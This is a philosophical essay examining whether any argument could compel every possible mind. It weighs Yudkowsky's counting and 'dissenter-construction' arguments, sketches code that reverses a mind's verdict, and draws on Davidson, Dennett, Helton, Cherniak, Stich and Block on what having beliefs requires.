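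The claim that prices always increase when demand rises and supply stays constant is probably false as it stands. We could add "so long as no natural disasters interfere with the market", but other things might interfere too. If we end the list with "and nothing else interferes", we risk saying that prices increase except when they don't. Likewise, if someone treats every case where Euclid's proof fails to persuade as a sign of abnormal conditions, their claim that it persuades everyone under normal conditions means only that it persuades the people it persuades.

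One could try to list everything that might interfere. Bird raises two objections to doing this for poisons, and both carry over to arguments. First, an antidote to one poison may do nothing against another. A man who has taken dimercaprol, an antidote to arsenic, will still die if a cobra bites him. If we define a poison as something that kills people who have taken no antidote to *any* poison, the definition doesn't cover his case, so it can't help explain his death. Similarly, if we say that good arguments persuade people who have met no defeater of any argument, this doesn't explain why Euclid's proof persuades Ruth after she has talked to the stationmaster. Bird's second objection is that nobody could complete the list.

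Requiring *ideal* conditions is worse. Turyn's *On dispositional masks* reports an objection from Manley and Wasserman that this would make everything disposed to do whatever it possibly could. A sheet of paper would break when dropped if the conditions were ideal for breaking it, but paper isn't fragile. Likewise, we would all be disposed to accept an argument that whales are fish if it would persuade us under some conditions.

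In his discussion of colour, Johnston excludes accounts that specify the right conditions as "whatever it takes" to get the right response, because anyone can give such an account without knowing what the conditions are. We can similarly avoid this by describing the conditions without mentioning whether the argument persuades the listener. For example, we can specify that the listener is awake and sober, can hear the speaker, has an hour to spare, and has received no misleading information about the subject. A claim about what happens under these conditions has definite content and could be false.

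In the model, the claim is false because No meets all these conditions and still rejects everything. A careful clause about normal conditions accounts for Ruth's sleep and the stationmaster's mistake, but it can't make a stubborn mind persuadable. Calling No's wiring abnormal only because arguments don't work on No would make the clause empty again.

### Whether rewiring is a circumstance

A defender of universal reach might say that even No would accept Euclid's proof in some circumstance, namely after a surgeon had rewired No to work like Ruth. The earlier requirement that the mind's grasp of the argument must produce the belief doesn't exclude this, because the surgery is over by the time the rewired mind follows the proof and accepts it in the ordinary way.

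If rewiring counts as a circumstance, it has to count for every mind. Suppose a surgeon could turn any of the three minds into Yes or into No. Each argument now has universal reach, since each of the minds could become Yes. But "one constant mind", originally the only true claim of the five, is now false, because even Yes could become No. The results now depend on what a surgeon could build, and hardly at all on the minds we started with.

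Yudkowsky would say that the surgeon has replaced No with a different mind. He writes that the code is not given to an AI, because "the code *is* the AI", so nobody could remain the same while all the code changed. But a mind must be able to survive some physical changes, because falling asleep and learning algebra both change the brain. In the same essay he allows for an AI that reviews and revises its own code, as long as its existing design determines how.

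Fara's distinction between the milk and the operation helps somewhat here. Being drunk is temporary, so it is reasonable to treat it as a circumstance. A permanent operation on how somebody reasons changes what they are disposed to accept, but it doesn't necessarily make them someone else. A man whose personality changes after a brain injury is usually still the same person to his family and in law, even if no argument now affects him as it used to.

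The question about all minds therefore needs a narrower notion of sameness than personal identity. I think the best choice is to count a change as a circumstance if it is temporary or comes about through the mind's own ways of learning and revising its beliefs. A child who can't follow Euclid's proof today may follow it after years of school, and this would count in favour of universal reach, whereas an operation that installed the ability overnight would not. Some cases will be borderline, such as a drug that permanently improves concentration, but without some such restriction, any mind could count as persuadable merely because it could be replaced.

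### Which minds to include

Narrowing the domain of minds can make the claims about every mind true, but it can't make them false. "One constant mind" can only change from true to false, for example if the narrower domain excludes the only such mind.

The widest domain usually considered is *all physically possible minds*. If even one of them is like No, then no argument has universal reach, and at least one mind is never persuadable. Total compulsion is false in this domain even without such a mind, because some minds sleep.

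One might instead include only *minds that understand the argument*. This excludes dogs and infants for Euclid's proof, but it makes the domain depend on the argument, so a proof that only three people can follow has to convince only those three. Ruth is still a counterexample to total compulsion for the train argument, because she understands it but doubts the timetable. No might also remain in this domain, unless understanding an argument involves some readiness to accept it.

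If the domain contains only *rational minds*, No is presumably excluded. But rational minds respond to defeaters, so it would be odd to expect one argument from evidence to persuade them in every circumstance. A more sensible claim also restricts the circumstances, as van Inwagen's standard for philosophical arguments does. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' review of *The Problem of Evil*, he asks whether the argument's proponent would convince an audience of ideal agnostics in an ideal debate. In symbols, this is ∃A ∀m C(A, m, d), where m ranges over these agnostics and d is the debate.

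As McGrath and Kelly explain in *Are There any Successful Philosophical Arguments?* (2017), van Inwagen infers from the disagreements among philosophers that no argument for a substantive philosophical conclusion meets even this standard. *Evil and Philosophical Failure* raises the puzzle of why he accepts this result for his own standard when he rejects two stricter ones because no philosophical argument could meet them. His conclusion is only about philosophy, so it leaves open how mathematical proofs would do before a similar audience.

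*Human minds* are not a subset of rational minds, since some people are too young, too ill or too stubborn to reason well. No argument can compel all humans in all circumstances, because everyone sleeps and a sleeping person can't follow an argument. When Yudkowsky concedes that some arguments might compel any "neurologically intact human", he restricts the minds but again doesn't mention the circumstances. His example is an argument that persuades people to let an AI out of its box, though according to a footnote he is joking.

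Some candidates are more ordinary, such as the argument that the keys must be in the bag because they aren't in the jacket. Probably every neurologically intact adult would accept an argument of this form in some circumstance, at least after learning the words, so it may well have universal reach among them. This is an empirical claim, and finding one such adult whom the argument could never persuade would disprove it.

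## The case that a dissenting mind can always be built

*No Universally Compelling Arguments* contains two arguments for the existence of dissenting minds. In one, Yudkowsky counts the possible minds and concludes that there are too many for all of them to agree. In the other, he takes a mind that accepts an argument and describes how to build a similar mind that does not. The two have different premises, though they are easy to mistake for a single argument because they reach the same conclusion. The counting argument is much weaker.

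### Two to the trillionth chances

Yudkowsky first counted minds in *The Design Space of Minds-in-General*. If a mind could run on a computer, a string of bits (0s and 1s) could specify it completely. Each added bit doubles the number of possible strings, so a trillion bits allow 2^(10^12). One reader guessed that he chose a trillion because rough estimates of the information in a human brain are near that figure.

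The argument has three premises:

1. There are about two to the trillionth minds that a trillion bits or fewer can specify.
2. Each of them is a separate chance for a claim about all minds to be false.
3. "This argument persuades every mind" is a claim about all minds.

It seems to follow that the claim is almost certainly false, whatever the argument.

Suppose each mind independently has a chance of only one in a trillion of rejecting Euclid's proof. A trillion is about 2^40, so the expected number of dissenting minds is

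2^(10^12) / 10^12 ≈ 2^(10^12 − 40).

The total number of minds would have about 301 billion decimal digits, and the number of dissenters would have only 12 fewer digits. The chance that nobody dissents is about e^(−2^(10^12 − 40)), which is effectively zero.

Most strings of bits don't specify a mind. Phil Goetz, commenting on *No Universally Compelling Arguments*, suspected that minds are very rare in the spaces people imagine. He believed there were none among programs built from Boolean symbolic logic, where leading AI researchers had once expected to find them. But scarcity alone doesn't show that all minds would agree. If only one trillion-bit string in 2^(500 billion) specified a mind, there would still be 2^(500 billion) minds.

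There are also a great many possible arguments, and a commenter in 2013 thought the reasoning might require comparing one infinity with another. But even if there were as many arguments as minds, the expected number of arguments that persuade every mind by luck would be 2^(10^12) × e^(−2^(10^12 − 40)), which is practically zero.

### Why the chances are not independent

These calculations all assume that each mind's response is independent of every other's, but minds that share a way of reasoning will tend to accept the same proofs. The assumption would be reasonable if a single bit in the specification determined whether a mind accepted Euclid's proof, because half of all strings would then have that bit set the other way.

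A commenter on *The Design Space of Minds-in-General* made this objection some months after the essay appeared, using the halting problem. No program can determine, for every program, whether that program will stop or run forever. So no mind that runs on a computer can do this either, even though the claim that some mind can do it has two to the trillionth chances to be true.

Another reader replied that Yudkowsky had allowed for such cases. Yudkowsky claimed only that some mind has "almost any kind of logically consistent property you care to imagine", and the ability to solve this problem is not a consistent property of a program. The reply is fair, but it means that counting possible minds adds little to the argument. We would first have to find out whether a mind that rejects Euclid's proof in every circumstance is possible, and if it is, we already have a dissenting mind without counting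 the others.

In 2013 someone defended the counting argument by giving each mind an even chance of accepting a given argument, so that n minds would all accept it with probability 1/2^n. The reader who had defended Kant rejected the assumption of an even chance. The defender answered that for any probability other than 0 or 1, the chance that every mind accepts the argument still approaches zero as the number of minds grows. The Kantian reader replied that people who believe in a universal argument think the structure of a mind makes acceptance certain, not just highly probable.

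A calculation shows how much this matters. Let s be your probability that something about being a mind guarantees acceptance of Euclid's proof. If there is such a guarantee, all minds accept the proof, however many there are. If there isn't, suppose they respond independently, as before. The probability that every mind accepts the proof is then

s × 1 + (1 − s) × (practically 0) ≈ s.

If s was 1/10 before you counted the minds, the probability that all minds accept the proof is still 1/10 afterwards. Counting only rules out that they all accept it by coincidence, which nobody had suggested.

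### Hydrogen, odd primes and self-refutation

Another objection from 2013 is that a trillion bits can specify an enormous number of DNA sequences, yet every one of them contains hydrogen. A commenter on *No Universally Compelling Arguments* similarly observed that the whole numbers from one to a trillion are all positive, although there are a trillion chances for one of them not to be.

One can reply that we know why these generalisations are true. Hydrogen is part of the chemical structure of DNA, and every number in the list is at least one. Without such a reason, it would be rash to claim that all possible DNA sequences contain a particular run of fifty letters, even if every sequence anybody had examined did. A claim about a huge number of things can easily be true, but we need some reason to believe it. Anyone who thinks an argument persuades all minds should therefore say what feature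 of minds would explain why it does.

The Kantian reader also questioned whether the conclusion follows. Even if most claims about all minds are false, the claim that "this argument persuades every mind" might be an exception. Most prime numbers are odd, for example, but 2 is prime and even.

Another participant answered that the conclusion is only about what is likely. If somebody draws a number at random from the first million primes, you should bet that it is odd, since 999,999 of them are. Once you learn that the number is 2, you should change your mind. Likewise, you shouldn't believe that an argument persuades every mind unless you have a good reason to.

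The Kantian reader accepted this but said that nobody who defends such an argument has picked it at random. This seems right. A randomly picked claim about all minds might be that they all enjoy opera or all remember their childhoods, and the failure of such claims is poor evidence about Euclid's proof.

The same reader suspected that the argument refutes itself. Its main premise is that universal generalisations about minds are very likely false. If this premise is itself such a generalisation, it is very likely false too.

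Others replied that the premise is about statements, not minds: for most properties X, ¬∀m X(m). Similarly, saying that "all squares are rectangles" is hard to prove makes a claim about that sentence, not about every square. The Kantian reader agreed that the premise, put this way, does not refute itself. Because it concerns only *most* generalisations, it could be true even if it were one of them.

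Counting possible minds therefore gives us only a starting presumption against claims about all minds, and any good reason to believe a particular claim can outweigh it. In *The Design Space of Minds-in-General*, Yudkowsky warns that people often predict what any mind would do by imagining themselves in its place. The number of possible minds is still a good reason to distrust such predictions, but it doesn't show that for every argument, some possible mind would reject it.

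### How to build a dissenter

Yudkowsky's other argument does not depend on how many minds there are. It is that any physical system that assents could be altered so that it does not, for example by adding the little grey man who reverses the transistor's output. Its premises are roughly these:

1. When a mind accepts an argument, it does so by a physical process.
2. For any such process, a similar one is physically possible that takes in the same argument but does not end in assent.
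3. A system that works in this second way is a mind that does not believe the conclusion.

To find a dissenter from a given argument, we can start with any physical mind. If the argument never persuades it, that mind is our dissenter. If the argument does persuade it, we build a version altered so that it isn't persuaded. MinibearRex (2012), in *[SEQ RERUN] No Universally Compelling Arguments* reprints a summary that makes the stronger claim that one can specify a mind that draws any conclusion from any argument. Yudkowsky needs only a mind that fails to draw one particular conclusion.

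We can replace the grey man with a few lines of code. Suppose `original` runs a mind that accepts Euclid's proof. A crude way to make a dissenter would be to block the text of the proof:

```
def censor(words):
    if words == EUCLIDS_PROOF:
        return "not convinced"
    return original(words)
```

This fails if somebody rewords the proof. If a speaker gives it in French, or calls the primes q instead of p, the words no longer match, and the original mind hears the proof and accepts it. One could add the French version to the list, but there would always be other wordings.

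It works better to check the verdict:

```
def dissenter(words):
    verdict = original(words)
    if verdict == "convinced":
        return "not convinced"
    return verdict
```

Here the original mind hears the whole argument, and the program then reverses any favourable verdict. Rewording the proof no longer helps, because any version that persuades the original mind produces the verdict "convinced", which the program reverses. The same goes for proofs that nobody has thought of yet. The program doesn't need its own test for persuasive arguments, because it uses the original mind's verdict.

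This dissenter rejects everything, like the mind No in the earlier model. We could build a less extreme one that reverses the original mind's verdict only when that mind recognises the conclusion as meaning that there are infinitely many primes. It would resemble some of the minds Hallquist imagines in *No Universally Compelling Arguments in Math or Science*. Those minds get along well in the world but are "irredeemably crazy on particular questions". He thinks they are easy to imagine as more extreme versions of people we already know.

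The program leaves unfavourable verdicts alone, since reversing them could make the mind accept the argument in some circumstances. In 2013, a commenter proposed a mind that simulates another mind and always takes the opposite view. If an eminent mathematician wrongly told the simulated mind that Euclid's proof contained an error, the simulated mind would reject the proof and its opposite would accept it. The proof would then persuade both minds, though in different circumstances, so they would not be a counterexample to universal reach. Yudkowsky's grey man has a similar limitation because he climbs out at one particular time. For the mind to reject the argument in every circumstance, he would have to climb out whenever somebody presented it, just as the program acts every time.

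There are easier ways to build something that an argument won't persuade. Commenters suggested a mind that destroys itself on hearing the argument, one that understands no language, and a program that only prints the number 3. But a defender of universal arguments could fairly object that none of these considers the argument. The reversing program is a better example because the original mind inside it considers the argument as carefully as before.

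If the construction works, it also shows that dissenters are not rare, which the counting argument could not show from the number of possible minds alone. If the extra code takes up a thousand bits, each accepting mind that is at least a thousand bits under the trillion-bit limit has a dissenting counterpart within the limit, and different minds have different counterparts.

### Whether somebody could always make the change

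Yudkowsky's general principle is that for every lawful system that "zigs" at certain points, one should be able to specify another that "zags" there. This is plausible only for behaviour that depends on how a system's parts are arranged. Taken literally, the principle is false, because no rearrangement of parts would produce a physical system that travels faster than light after hearing Euclid's proof.

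Assent, at least in a computer, seems to be a physical output that can be reversed. If a high voltage represents assent, an inverter, one of the simplest components in electronics, can turn it into a low one. A brain presumably has no single part that controls assent, so changing one belief might mean changing many connections. But one dissenter is enough to refute a claim about all minds, and that dissenter could be a computer.

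Yudkowsky says that believers in universal arguments seem to imagine a little blue woman, whom nobody built into the system, coming out to strangle the grey man. A commenter asked what would happen if she had a legitimate cause to come out every time. Somebody could build her into a mind, and that mind would assent to the argument. But the argument would be universal only if she were in every possible mind, and anyone who can build a mind with her in it can presumably build another without her.

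Goetz objected that the real world restricts which minds are possible. A mind that has to look after itself can't be just any program, and a society of minds that evolve or compete for resources is more restricted still. He thought sufficiently intelligent AIs in such conditions might differ from one another less than humans do. A later commenter argued that an AI capable of a wide range of tasks needs an accurate model of the world, so it will tend to believe that the sky is blue if there is plenty of evidence for it.

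These are good reasons to expect a lot of agreement among the minds that people are likely to build or meet, but they don't rule out a dissenter that somebody deliberately builds and looks after. Some dissenters wouldn't even need looking after. A mind that was wrong only about prime numbers could probably work for years without help in any field except mathematics.

### What a dualist could deny

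The first premise resembles *physicalism*, the view that everything, including the mind, is physical. Yudkowsky writes that any thought "has to be implemented somewhere, in a physical system". Yampolskiy makes a related assumption, equating all minds with software, and then proves that there are infinitely many minds. A *dualist* holds that at least part of the mind is not physical.

The construction requires only that *some* minds are physical or could be run on a computer, because one dissenting mind is enough. This is a much weaker assumption than physicalism. A dualist who believes that humans have souls can still accept a dissenting machine if they think a machine could have beliefs without a soul.

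To resist this construction, a dualist has to claim that nothing without a soul is a mind, but even that isn't enough, because somebody could put the grey man into the brain of a creature with a soul. Some dualists think that beliefs are not physical but depend on the state of the brain according to strict laws. On their view, a suitable change to the brain would also change the belief.

The dualist therefore needs a soul that can assent regardless of what happens in the brain. The grey man could then control only the creature's voice and limbs. A woman with such a soul might be wholly convinced by Euclid's proof and horrified to hear herself deny it.

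Even this would not give us a universal argument, because it would block only one way of producing dissenters. Every soul would still have to accept the argument, and being non-physical does not guarantee that. Some souls might be foolish, or stubborn from the start. A dualist who believes that souls are free to reject what they understand has a special reason to expect dissent.

This is why Yudkowsky's imagined ghost also needs its core of reasonableness. If every mind had such a core, the right argument might persuade them all, but it would do so because they were reasonable, not because they were immaterial. A physicalist could equally hold that a physical system must be reasonable in certain ways to be a mind.

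### Reversing an output and reversing a belief

The third premise is the most doubtful. In Yudkowsky's example, −3 volts *indicates* that the mind has not assented, but an indicator can be wrong. If kidnappers force a mathematician to sign a statement that there are only finitely many primes, they haven't changed what she believes.

One of the first commenters on *No Universally Compelling Arguments* described a case like this. An *upload*, a copy of a person's mind running on a computer, is connected to a voice-recognition device. Whenever the device detects someone asking whether the sky is blue, it resets the upload to the state it was once in after hearing someone ask whether the sky is green. The upload will presumably answer "no". The commenter considered the upload a mind and the device external to it. That is surely right, because the upload is correctly answering a question about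 green and still believes that the sky is blue.

One could raise the same objection to the reversing program. Every time it is given Euclid's proof, it runs the original mind, which is convinced. Perhaps the program believes the conclusion and only misreports its belief.

Whether this is so depends on where in the system the reversal happens. If it changes only what appears on the screen, the system will still confidently use Euclid's method when asked to find a prime that isn't on a given list, which suggests that it believes the theorem after all. If the reversal happens before the verdict reaches the system's memory or affects anything else it does, the system will remember the proof as a failure. It won't use the theorem in other proofs or bet that there is always another prime to find.

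In this second version, the original mind's conviction lasts for an instant and has no further effects, so it is doubtful that the whole system ever believes the conclusion. We could also avoid the problem by intervening slightly earlier, as the grey man does, so that the process never reaches a favourable verdict.

To dissent, the altered system only has to lack the belief that there are infinitely many primes. It doesn't have to believe that there are finitely many. A builder could easily arrange this, but it is harder to show that the system is still a mind. A defender of universal arguments can accept that such a system could be built and reply that if it follows each step of a proof but fails to draw the conclusion, it has not understood the proof, or even that it has no beliefs at all.

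## Whether anything that counts as a mind must respond to reasons

Some philosophers hold that a system that cannot respond to any reason has no beliefs, however fluently it talks. A loudspeaker playing a recording of the sentence "there are only seven primes", for example, will keep playing it whatever proof it is given, but it has no opinion about primes. On this view, building a system that no argument could persuade would not refute a claim about all minds, because the system would not be a mind that rejects an argument.

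The strength of this reply depends on what having beliefs requires. If a mind only has to respond to some reasons or other, different minds might respond to different reasons, and no single argument would persuade them all. To defend the claim that Euclid's proof compels every mind, one has to show that nothing could have beliefs without being open to that particular proof.

### Counting other people right in most matters

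The American philosopher Donald Davidson gave the best-known argument that believers must be largely rational. In his essay "Radical Interpretation", he asks how an interpreter could work out what a speaker means and believes without a dictionary or any knowledge of the speaker's language. *Davidson: Radical Interpretation*, a forum exposition of the essay, explains the argument using the example of Kurt, who says "Es regnet".

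The interpreter can see that it is raining and that Kurt holds the sentence "Es regnet" true. He holds it true partly because of what it means and partly because of what he believes about the weather. She could work out either the meaning or the belief from the other, but she knows neither. Davidson's solution is to assume that Kurt and his neighbours are mostly right about their surroundings. If they accept the sentence in the rain and reject it in sunshine, it probably means that it is raining. If she had guessed that it means the sun is shining, she would have to think they were constantly wrong about the weather, so she would drop the guess.

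Philosophers call this assumption the *principle of charity*. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* divides it into coherence, which means reading a speaker as broadly consistent, and correspondence, which means reading the speaker as broadly right about the world. Davidson (1974) writes in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* that if we want to understand other people, "we must count them right in most matters", whether we like it or not.

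We do this all the time in our own language. Davidson imagines that you and a companion see a ketch sail by. A ketch is a two-masted boat that differs from a yawl in where its smaller mast stands. Your companion says, "Look at that handsome yawl." He may have mistaken one boat for the other, but if he has good eyesight and a clear view, he more likely uses the word differently from you.

Davidson concludes that if we cannot interpret a creature's behaviour as expressing beliefs that are mostly consistent and true by our standards, we have no reason to think it has any beliefs. He still allows for mistakes that we can explain, and says his method is meant to make disagreement meaningful, not to eliminate it.

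The program that reverses a mathematician's verdict only when the conclusion is that there are infinitely many primes can count, talk about the weather and play chess as well as the mathematician can. An interpreter might suspect at first that it means something else by "prime", as the man on the shore did by "yawl". But if it correctly calls 97 prime and 91 not, she will decide that it is wrong about one theorem. The mistake is also easy to explain, because she can find its cause by reading the code. Although charity rules out a believer that is wrong about nearly everything, it allows a believer to be wrong about any particular thing.

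When a creature's behaviour makes no sense to us, Davidson concludes only that we have no reason to credit it with beliefs. The forum exposition suggests that dolphins might have beliefs too different from ours to translate, in which case we could neither call them rational nor deny that they are. Davidson went further, holding that a fully informed interpreter could learn everything there is to learn about what a speaker believes. *The Relevance of Radical Interpretation* identifies this step, in which he uses the constraints on a successful interpreter to infer what having beliefs requires. Without that step, there might be minds that nobody could interpret.

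### Treating a system as rational in order to predict it

Daniel Dennett, another American philosopher, starts from prediction instead of translation. In *True Believers* (1981), he describes a method he calls the *intentional stance*. You treat something as a rational agent and work out what it ought to believe, given where it has been and what matters to it, and what it ought to want. Then you predict that it will do whatever would best satisfy those desires if those beliefs were true. For example, you can predict that a chess computer will leave your knight alone because it knows that it would lose a rook by taking it.

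To predict an agent's behaviour, Dennett starts by assuming that it is perfectly rational, so that it believes everything that follows from its beliefs and never contradicts itself. He then weakens that assumption as the facts require. He claims that anything whose behaviour we can reliably predict in this way, over a wide range of cases, is a believer in the fullest sense.

False beliefs need a special explanation, and that explanation will consist mostly of true beliefs. A man who believes there is a snake on the next barstool also believes, correctly, that he is in a bar, that the stool is less than a yard away and that he seems to see a snake on it. Dennett also tells of a man who phoned a biologist from a bar to settle a bet about whether rabbits are birds. When told they aren't, he swore and hung up. Dennett thinks the man might really have believed that rabbits are birds, but that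 we would need some explanation before accepting that he did. For the reversing program, the extra lines of code provide that explanation.

Dennett's test for belief is, in one respect, easy to pass. He applies the intentional stance to clams, and to a thermostat that turns off the boiler when it "comes to believe" the room is warm enough. A thermostat responds to temperature, not to arguments, so if it has even one belief, there are believers that no argument could persuade. Most people would rather say that thermostats have no beliefs, but then they need a stricter test than Dennett's.

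### Being able to give up a belief

Helton, in *If You Can't Change What You Believe, You Don't Believe It*, proposes a stricter test. She argues that if you believe something and have strong evidence against it that nothing else you know cancels, you must be able to revise the belief with the psychological mechanisms and skills you already have. Revising it can mean holding it less firmly, suspending it or dropping it.

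Helton distinguishes being able to revise a belief from being inclined to. Psychologists have found that people tend to keep their beliefs despite contrary evidence, but also that they moderate their views when somebody encourages them to consider the other side. A man who has clung to an opinion for forty years may still be able to give it up, even if he never does.

Her argument has two premises:

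1. Anyone who believes something and has strong, undefeated evidence against it has a rational obligation to revise the belief.
2. Anyone who has a rational obligation to revise a mental state can do so with their current mechanisms and skills.

It follows that anyone with such evidence can revise the belief. Helton supports the second premise with the example of a text in Mandarin. Somebody who reads Mandarin may be obliged to change her mind in light of the text, but somebody who doesn't has no such obligation, even though he could take lessons. Similarly, a woman working through a long proof at the limit of her mental capacity has no obligation to draw a conclusion that is beyond her.

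Affection or a grudge doesn't excuse you from responding to reasons. Suppose you love a friend so much that you can't believe she stole from you, despite overwhelming evidence. You still ought to revise your belief, because a mental state is stopping you rather than a missing skill. If you stopped loving her, you would see that she did it.

The hardest case for Helton is a woman she calls Sheryl, who correctly believes that the local farmers' market is on Fridays. A small brain lesion then leaves her unable to revise this one view. When the market moves to Sundays, her friends tell her so repeatedly, and she wanders into it one Sunday, but she still turns up every Friday. Helton concludes that Sheryl no longer believes the market is on Fridays and that her state must be something else, such as a supposition or a pretence.

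To make this less surprising, Helton argues that someone can sincerely say something, act on it and reason from it without believing it. She describes Carolyn, a teenager in a novel, who insists that her uncle is a vampire and organises much of her life around the idea. He is in fact molesting her, and the vampire fantasy is her way of coping. On Helton's reading, Carolyn doesn't believe that he is a vampire, because her belief about what he is really doing sustains the fantasy.

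Carolyn's case doesn't seem to help much with Sheryl's, because Sheryl has no hidden belief that the market is on Sundays. On the morning after the lesion, before anybody has moved the market, she will shop exactly as she did the week before, and it is hard to accept that she has lost any belief. One could instead reject Helton's first premise and conclude that Sheryl still has her belief but is no longer obliged to revise it. Helton rejects a similar principle, that we ought to form beliefs on good evidence, because combined with some findings in psychology it might imply that humans have no beliefs. A critic can likewise treat Sheryl's case as a reason to reject Helton's premise.

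If Helton is right, every mind can be changed by something in some circumstance, except a mind whose beliefs nothing could count against. But it doesn't follow that one argument changes every mind. Different minds may need different evidence, and the evidence need not be an argument. In Helton's first example, someone who thinks there is coffee changes her mind when she sees the empty pot.

Helton's test also applies only to beliefs a mind already has, not to how it forms new ones. A reversing program with no opinion about how many primes there are has nothing to revise, so it can reject Euclid's proof forever. Suppose instead that the program insisted there were finitely many primes and its code stopped it from ever reconsidering. She would deny that this was a belief, but the program still wouldn't believe that there are infinitely many. As long as it has ordinary beliefs about other things,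 it is still a mind that the proof fails to persuade.

### Delusions

Doctors meet real patients who resemble the imaginary Sheryl. A woman with Capgras delusion insists that an impostor has replaced her husband. Even when he answers questions that only her husband could answer, she replies that the impostor researched the answers.

McKay and Dennett (2009), in *The evolution of misbelief*, treat delusions as beliefs produced by a breakdown in the system that forms beliefs, unlike the ordinary mistakes a working system makes when it has incomplete information. Helton lists philosophers on both sides of the question of whether delusions are beliefs. Doubters can point out that many Capgras patients never call the police or look for the missing husband. But some do act on the delusion, occasionally by attacking the supposed impostor, and some come to doubt it during treatment.

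Helton suggests asking whether the patient is able to revise the delusion, even if she is disinclined to. An illness might mask this ability for a few months, as noise from a drill in the street can mask someone's ability to add, or it might destroy the ability. The answer may well differ between patients.

Whether delusions are beliefs matters less than one might expect to the question about all minds. The woman knows her address, recognises her sister and can add up a bill, so nobody doubts that she has a mind. Yet she doesn't accept the argument that the man in her kitchen is her husband, whether or not her talk of an impostor expresses a belief.

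### Some sound inferences but none in particular

In *Minimal Rationality* (1986), the American philosopher Christopher Cherniak argued that accounts like Davidson's and Dennett's start from an ideal that no finite creature could approach. Even checking one's beliefs for consistency would take too long. The standard method is a truth table, which has a row for every combination of true and false. Each additional independent belief doubles the number of rows, so 138 beliefs need 2^138 rows, about 3.5 × 10^41. Cherniak calculated that a computer checking each row in the time light takes to cross a proton would need roughly the age of the universe to finish.

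A system that made no sound inferences would have no beliefs. Suppose you were told that a man believes it is raining and that rain ruins suede, and that he wants to protect his suede shoes, but that none of this affects what he thinks or does. You would wonder in what sense he believed these things. Cherniak therefore requires a believer to make some, but not necessarily all, of the sound inferences that seem useful for getting what it wants.

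Cherniak's condition doesn't require a believer to make any particular inference. In a toy version, there are ten simple kinds of inference, and a believer must make at least half of them. One mind makes the first five and another makes the last five. Both are believers, but they have no kind of inference in common, and an argument that relies on the third kind can persuade only the first mind. Real minds presumably overlap far more than this. Still, anyone who says that all believers must accept Euclid's proof has to show that they all make the inferences it uses, which Cherniak's condition doesn't guarantee.

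Stephen Stich argued in *The Fragmentation of Reason* (1990) that even a minimal condition of rationality reflects more about us than about minds in general. He drew on experiments in which people reason badly. In the most famous, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described Linda, an outspoken woman who had been concerned with social justice as a student. Most participants thought she was more likely to be a bank teller and active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller. This is impossible, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Yet nobody inferred that the participants had no beliefs about Linda.

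According to Stich, when you say that someone believes it is raining, you are roughly comparing her state with the one that would lead you to say "It is raining." The comparison becomes less apt as her ways of reasoning become less like yours, but there is no definite point at which she stops having beliefs. The comparison also depends on who is making it, since creatures with very different habits of inference would find us as hard to describe as we would find them.

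A system too strange for us to call a believer might therefore have states that guide it to food and away from danger much as our beliefs guide us. Stich thinks it would be parochial to think it matters whether these states deserve to be called beliefs. He had earlier criticised Dennett along similar lines in *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (Stich 2011), where he complains of an "unfortunate infatuation with idealized rationality" and proposes a version of the intentional stance without it.

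If Stich is right, the claim that an argument persuades everything with beliefs is close to the claim that it persuades everything that thinks enough like us. That may be true of some arguments, but it is much weaker than what people hoped for from a universal argument. His view still doesn't make the loudspeaker a mind, because its recording doesn't guide what it does.

### What the reversing program believes

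A reversing program that denies Euclid's theorem but keeps using it presumably believes the theorem, while one that reverses the verdict before storing it presumably does not. We base these judgements on what the program does. In *Rambling thoughts on rambling topics*, the philosopher Martin Stokhof considers somebody who always lies. We can catch him because what he says is connected to what he does, as when he denies that it is raining and puts up an umbrella. If he could separate his words from his actions completely, we could never catch him.

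Suppose an employer pays a mathematician to hide her belief in the theorem. She hides it perfectly, never using the theorem in a proof and turning down every bet that depends on it. In these respects she behaves exactly like a program that reverses its verdict before storing it, yet she believes the theorem and the program apparently doesn't.

Dennett would have trouble telling the mathematician and the program apart if they behaved alike in every possible situation. Stich explains that Dennett describes two robots that both act like a woman called Mary. One works internally much as she does, and the other, Sally, uses a quite different method of computation. Dennett thinks this difference doesn't matter and that both have all of Mary's beliefs. He might reply that the mathematician isn't like the program, because she would start using the theorem if her employer stopped paying her.

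Ned Block devised the standard argument that behaviour alone can't settle such questions. In "Psychologism and Behaviorism" (1981), he imagines a machine that holds an hour-long typed conversation with a judge. Its programmers have stored every sensible conversation of that length. When the judge types a remark, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with it and types the next line. When the judge answers, the machine finds one that begins with all three lines, and so on. It might converse as well as any of us, but Block thinks it has the intelligence of a toaster, because the programmers did all the thinking.

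Nobody could build this machine. If the judge made only forty remarks and had a hundred sensible choices each time, there would be 100^40 = 10^80 sequences to store, about as many as there are atoms in the observable universe. Block's point is about what we mean by intelligence, so he only needs to describe the machine coherently.

If Block is right, a look-up table that answered every version of Euclid's proof with a clever objection would not be a dissenting mind, since it would never have considered the proof. For the same reason, a table of a convinced mathematician's answers would not accept the proof. The reversing program is different because it contains a mind that works through each step, which is the kind of internal processing that Block's machine lacks.

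Whether the program believes the theorem after this processing depends on what remains of the original mind's conviction. If the original mind remembers its conviction and goes on thinking about primes, but the added code stops it from speaking or acting accordingly, the program resembles the mathematician with the secretive employer, and somebody inside it believes the theorem. If nothing of the conviction remains, the program does not believe the theorem, since neither its behaviour nor its internal workings show any such belief.

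### Winning by definition

A commenter on *No Universally Compelling Arguments in Math or Science* called refusing to count unpersuaded systems as minds "a dodge, at best". Davidson similarly believed that any activity we can't translate isn't speech, but thought this needed an argument and refused to simply stipulate it.

A test for being a mind avoids this complaint if we can state and apply it without mentioning the arguments in question. One such test is whether something tends to reach true conclusions from many kinds of evidence, which another commenter proposed as a definition of sanity. In an impossible world where modus ponens led to false conclusions, a mind that passed this test would not use it, so passing the test doesn't just mean using modus ponens.

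Another possible test is whether a mind can function in a reasonably complicated environment. Imagine one that reasons: "I don't want to die. If I drink this poison, I will die. So I should drink it." It drinks the poison, and soon it is no longer a mind of any kind. We can say that a mind functions if wanting things generally makes it more likely to get them. For most outcomes o that matter to it,

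P(o happens | the mind wants o) > P(o happens | the mind does not want o).

A woman who has tea on 90% of the mornings when she wants it, and on 10% of the mornings when she doesn't, meets this condition for tea. The poison drinker does not meet it for survival.

Functioning is a fair test, and it explains why we rarely meet minds that reason like the poison drinker. But a mind killed by its own reasoning still existed, and it may have rejected many arguments before it died. Some environments also reward bad reasoning. If someone replaced every glass of poison with lemonade and paid people to drink it, the poison drinker would make money.

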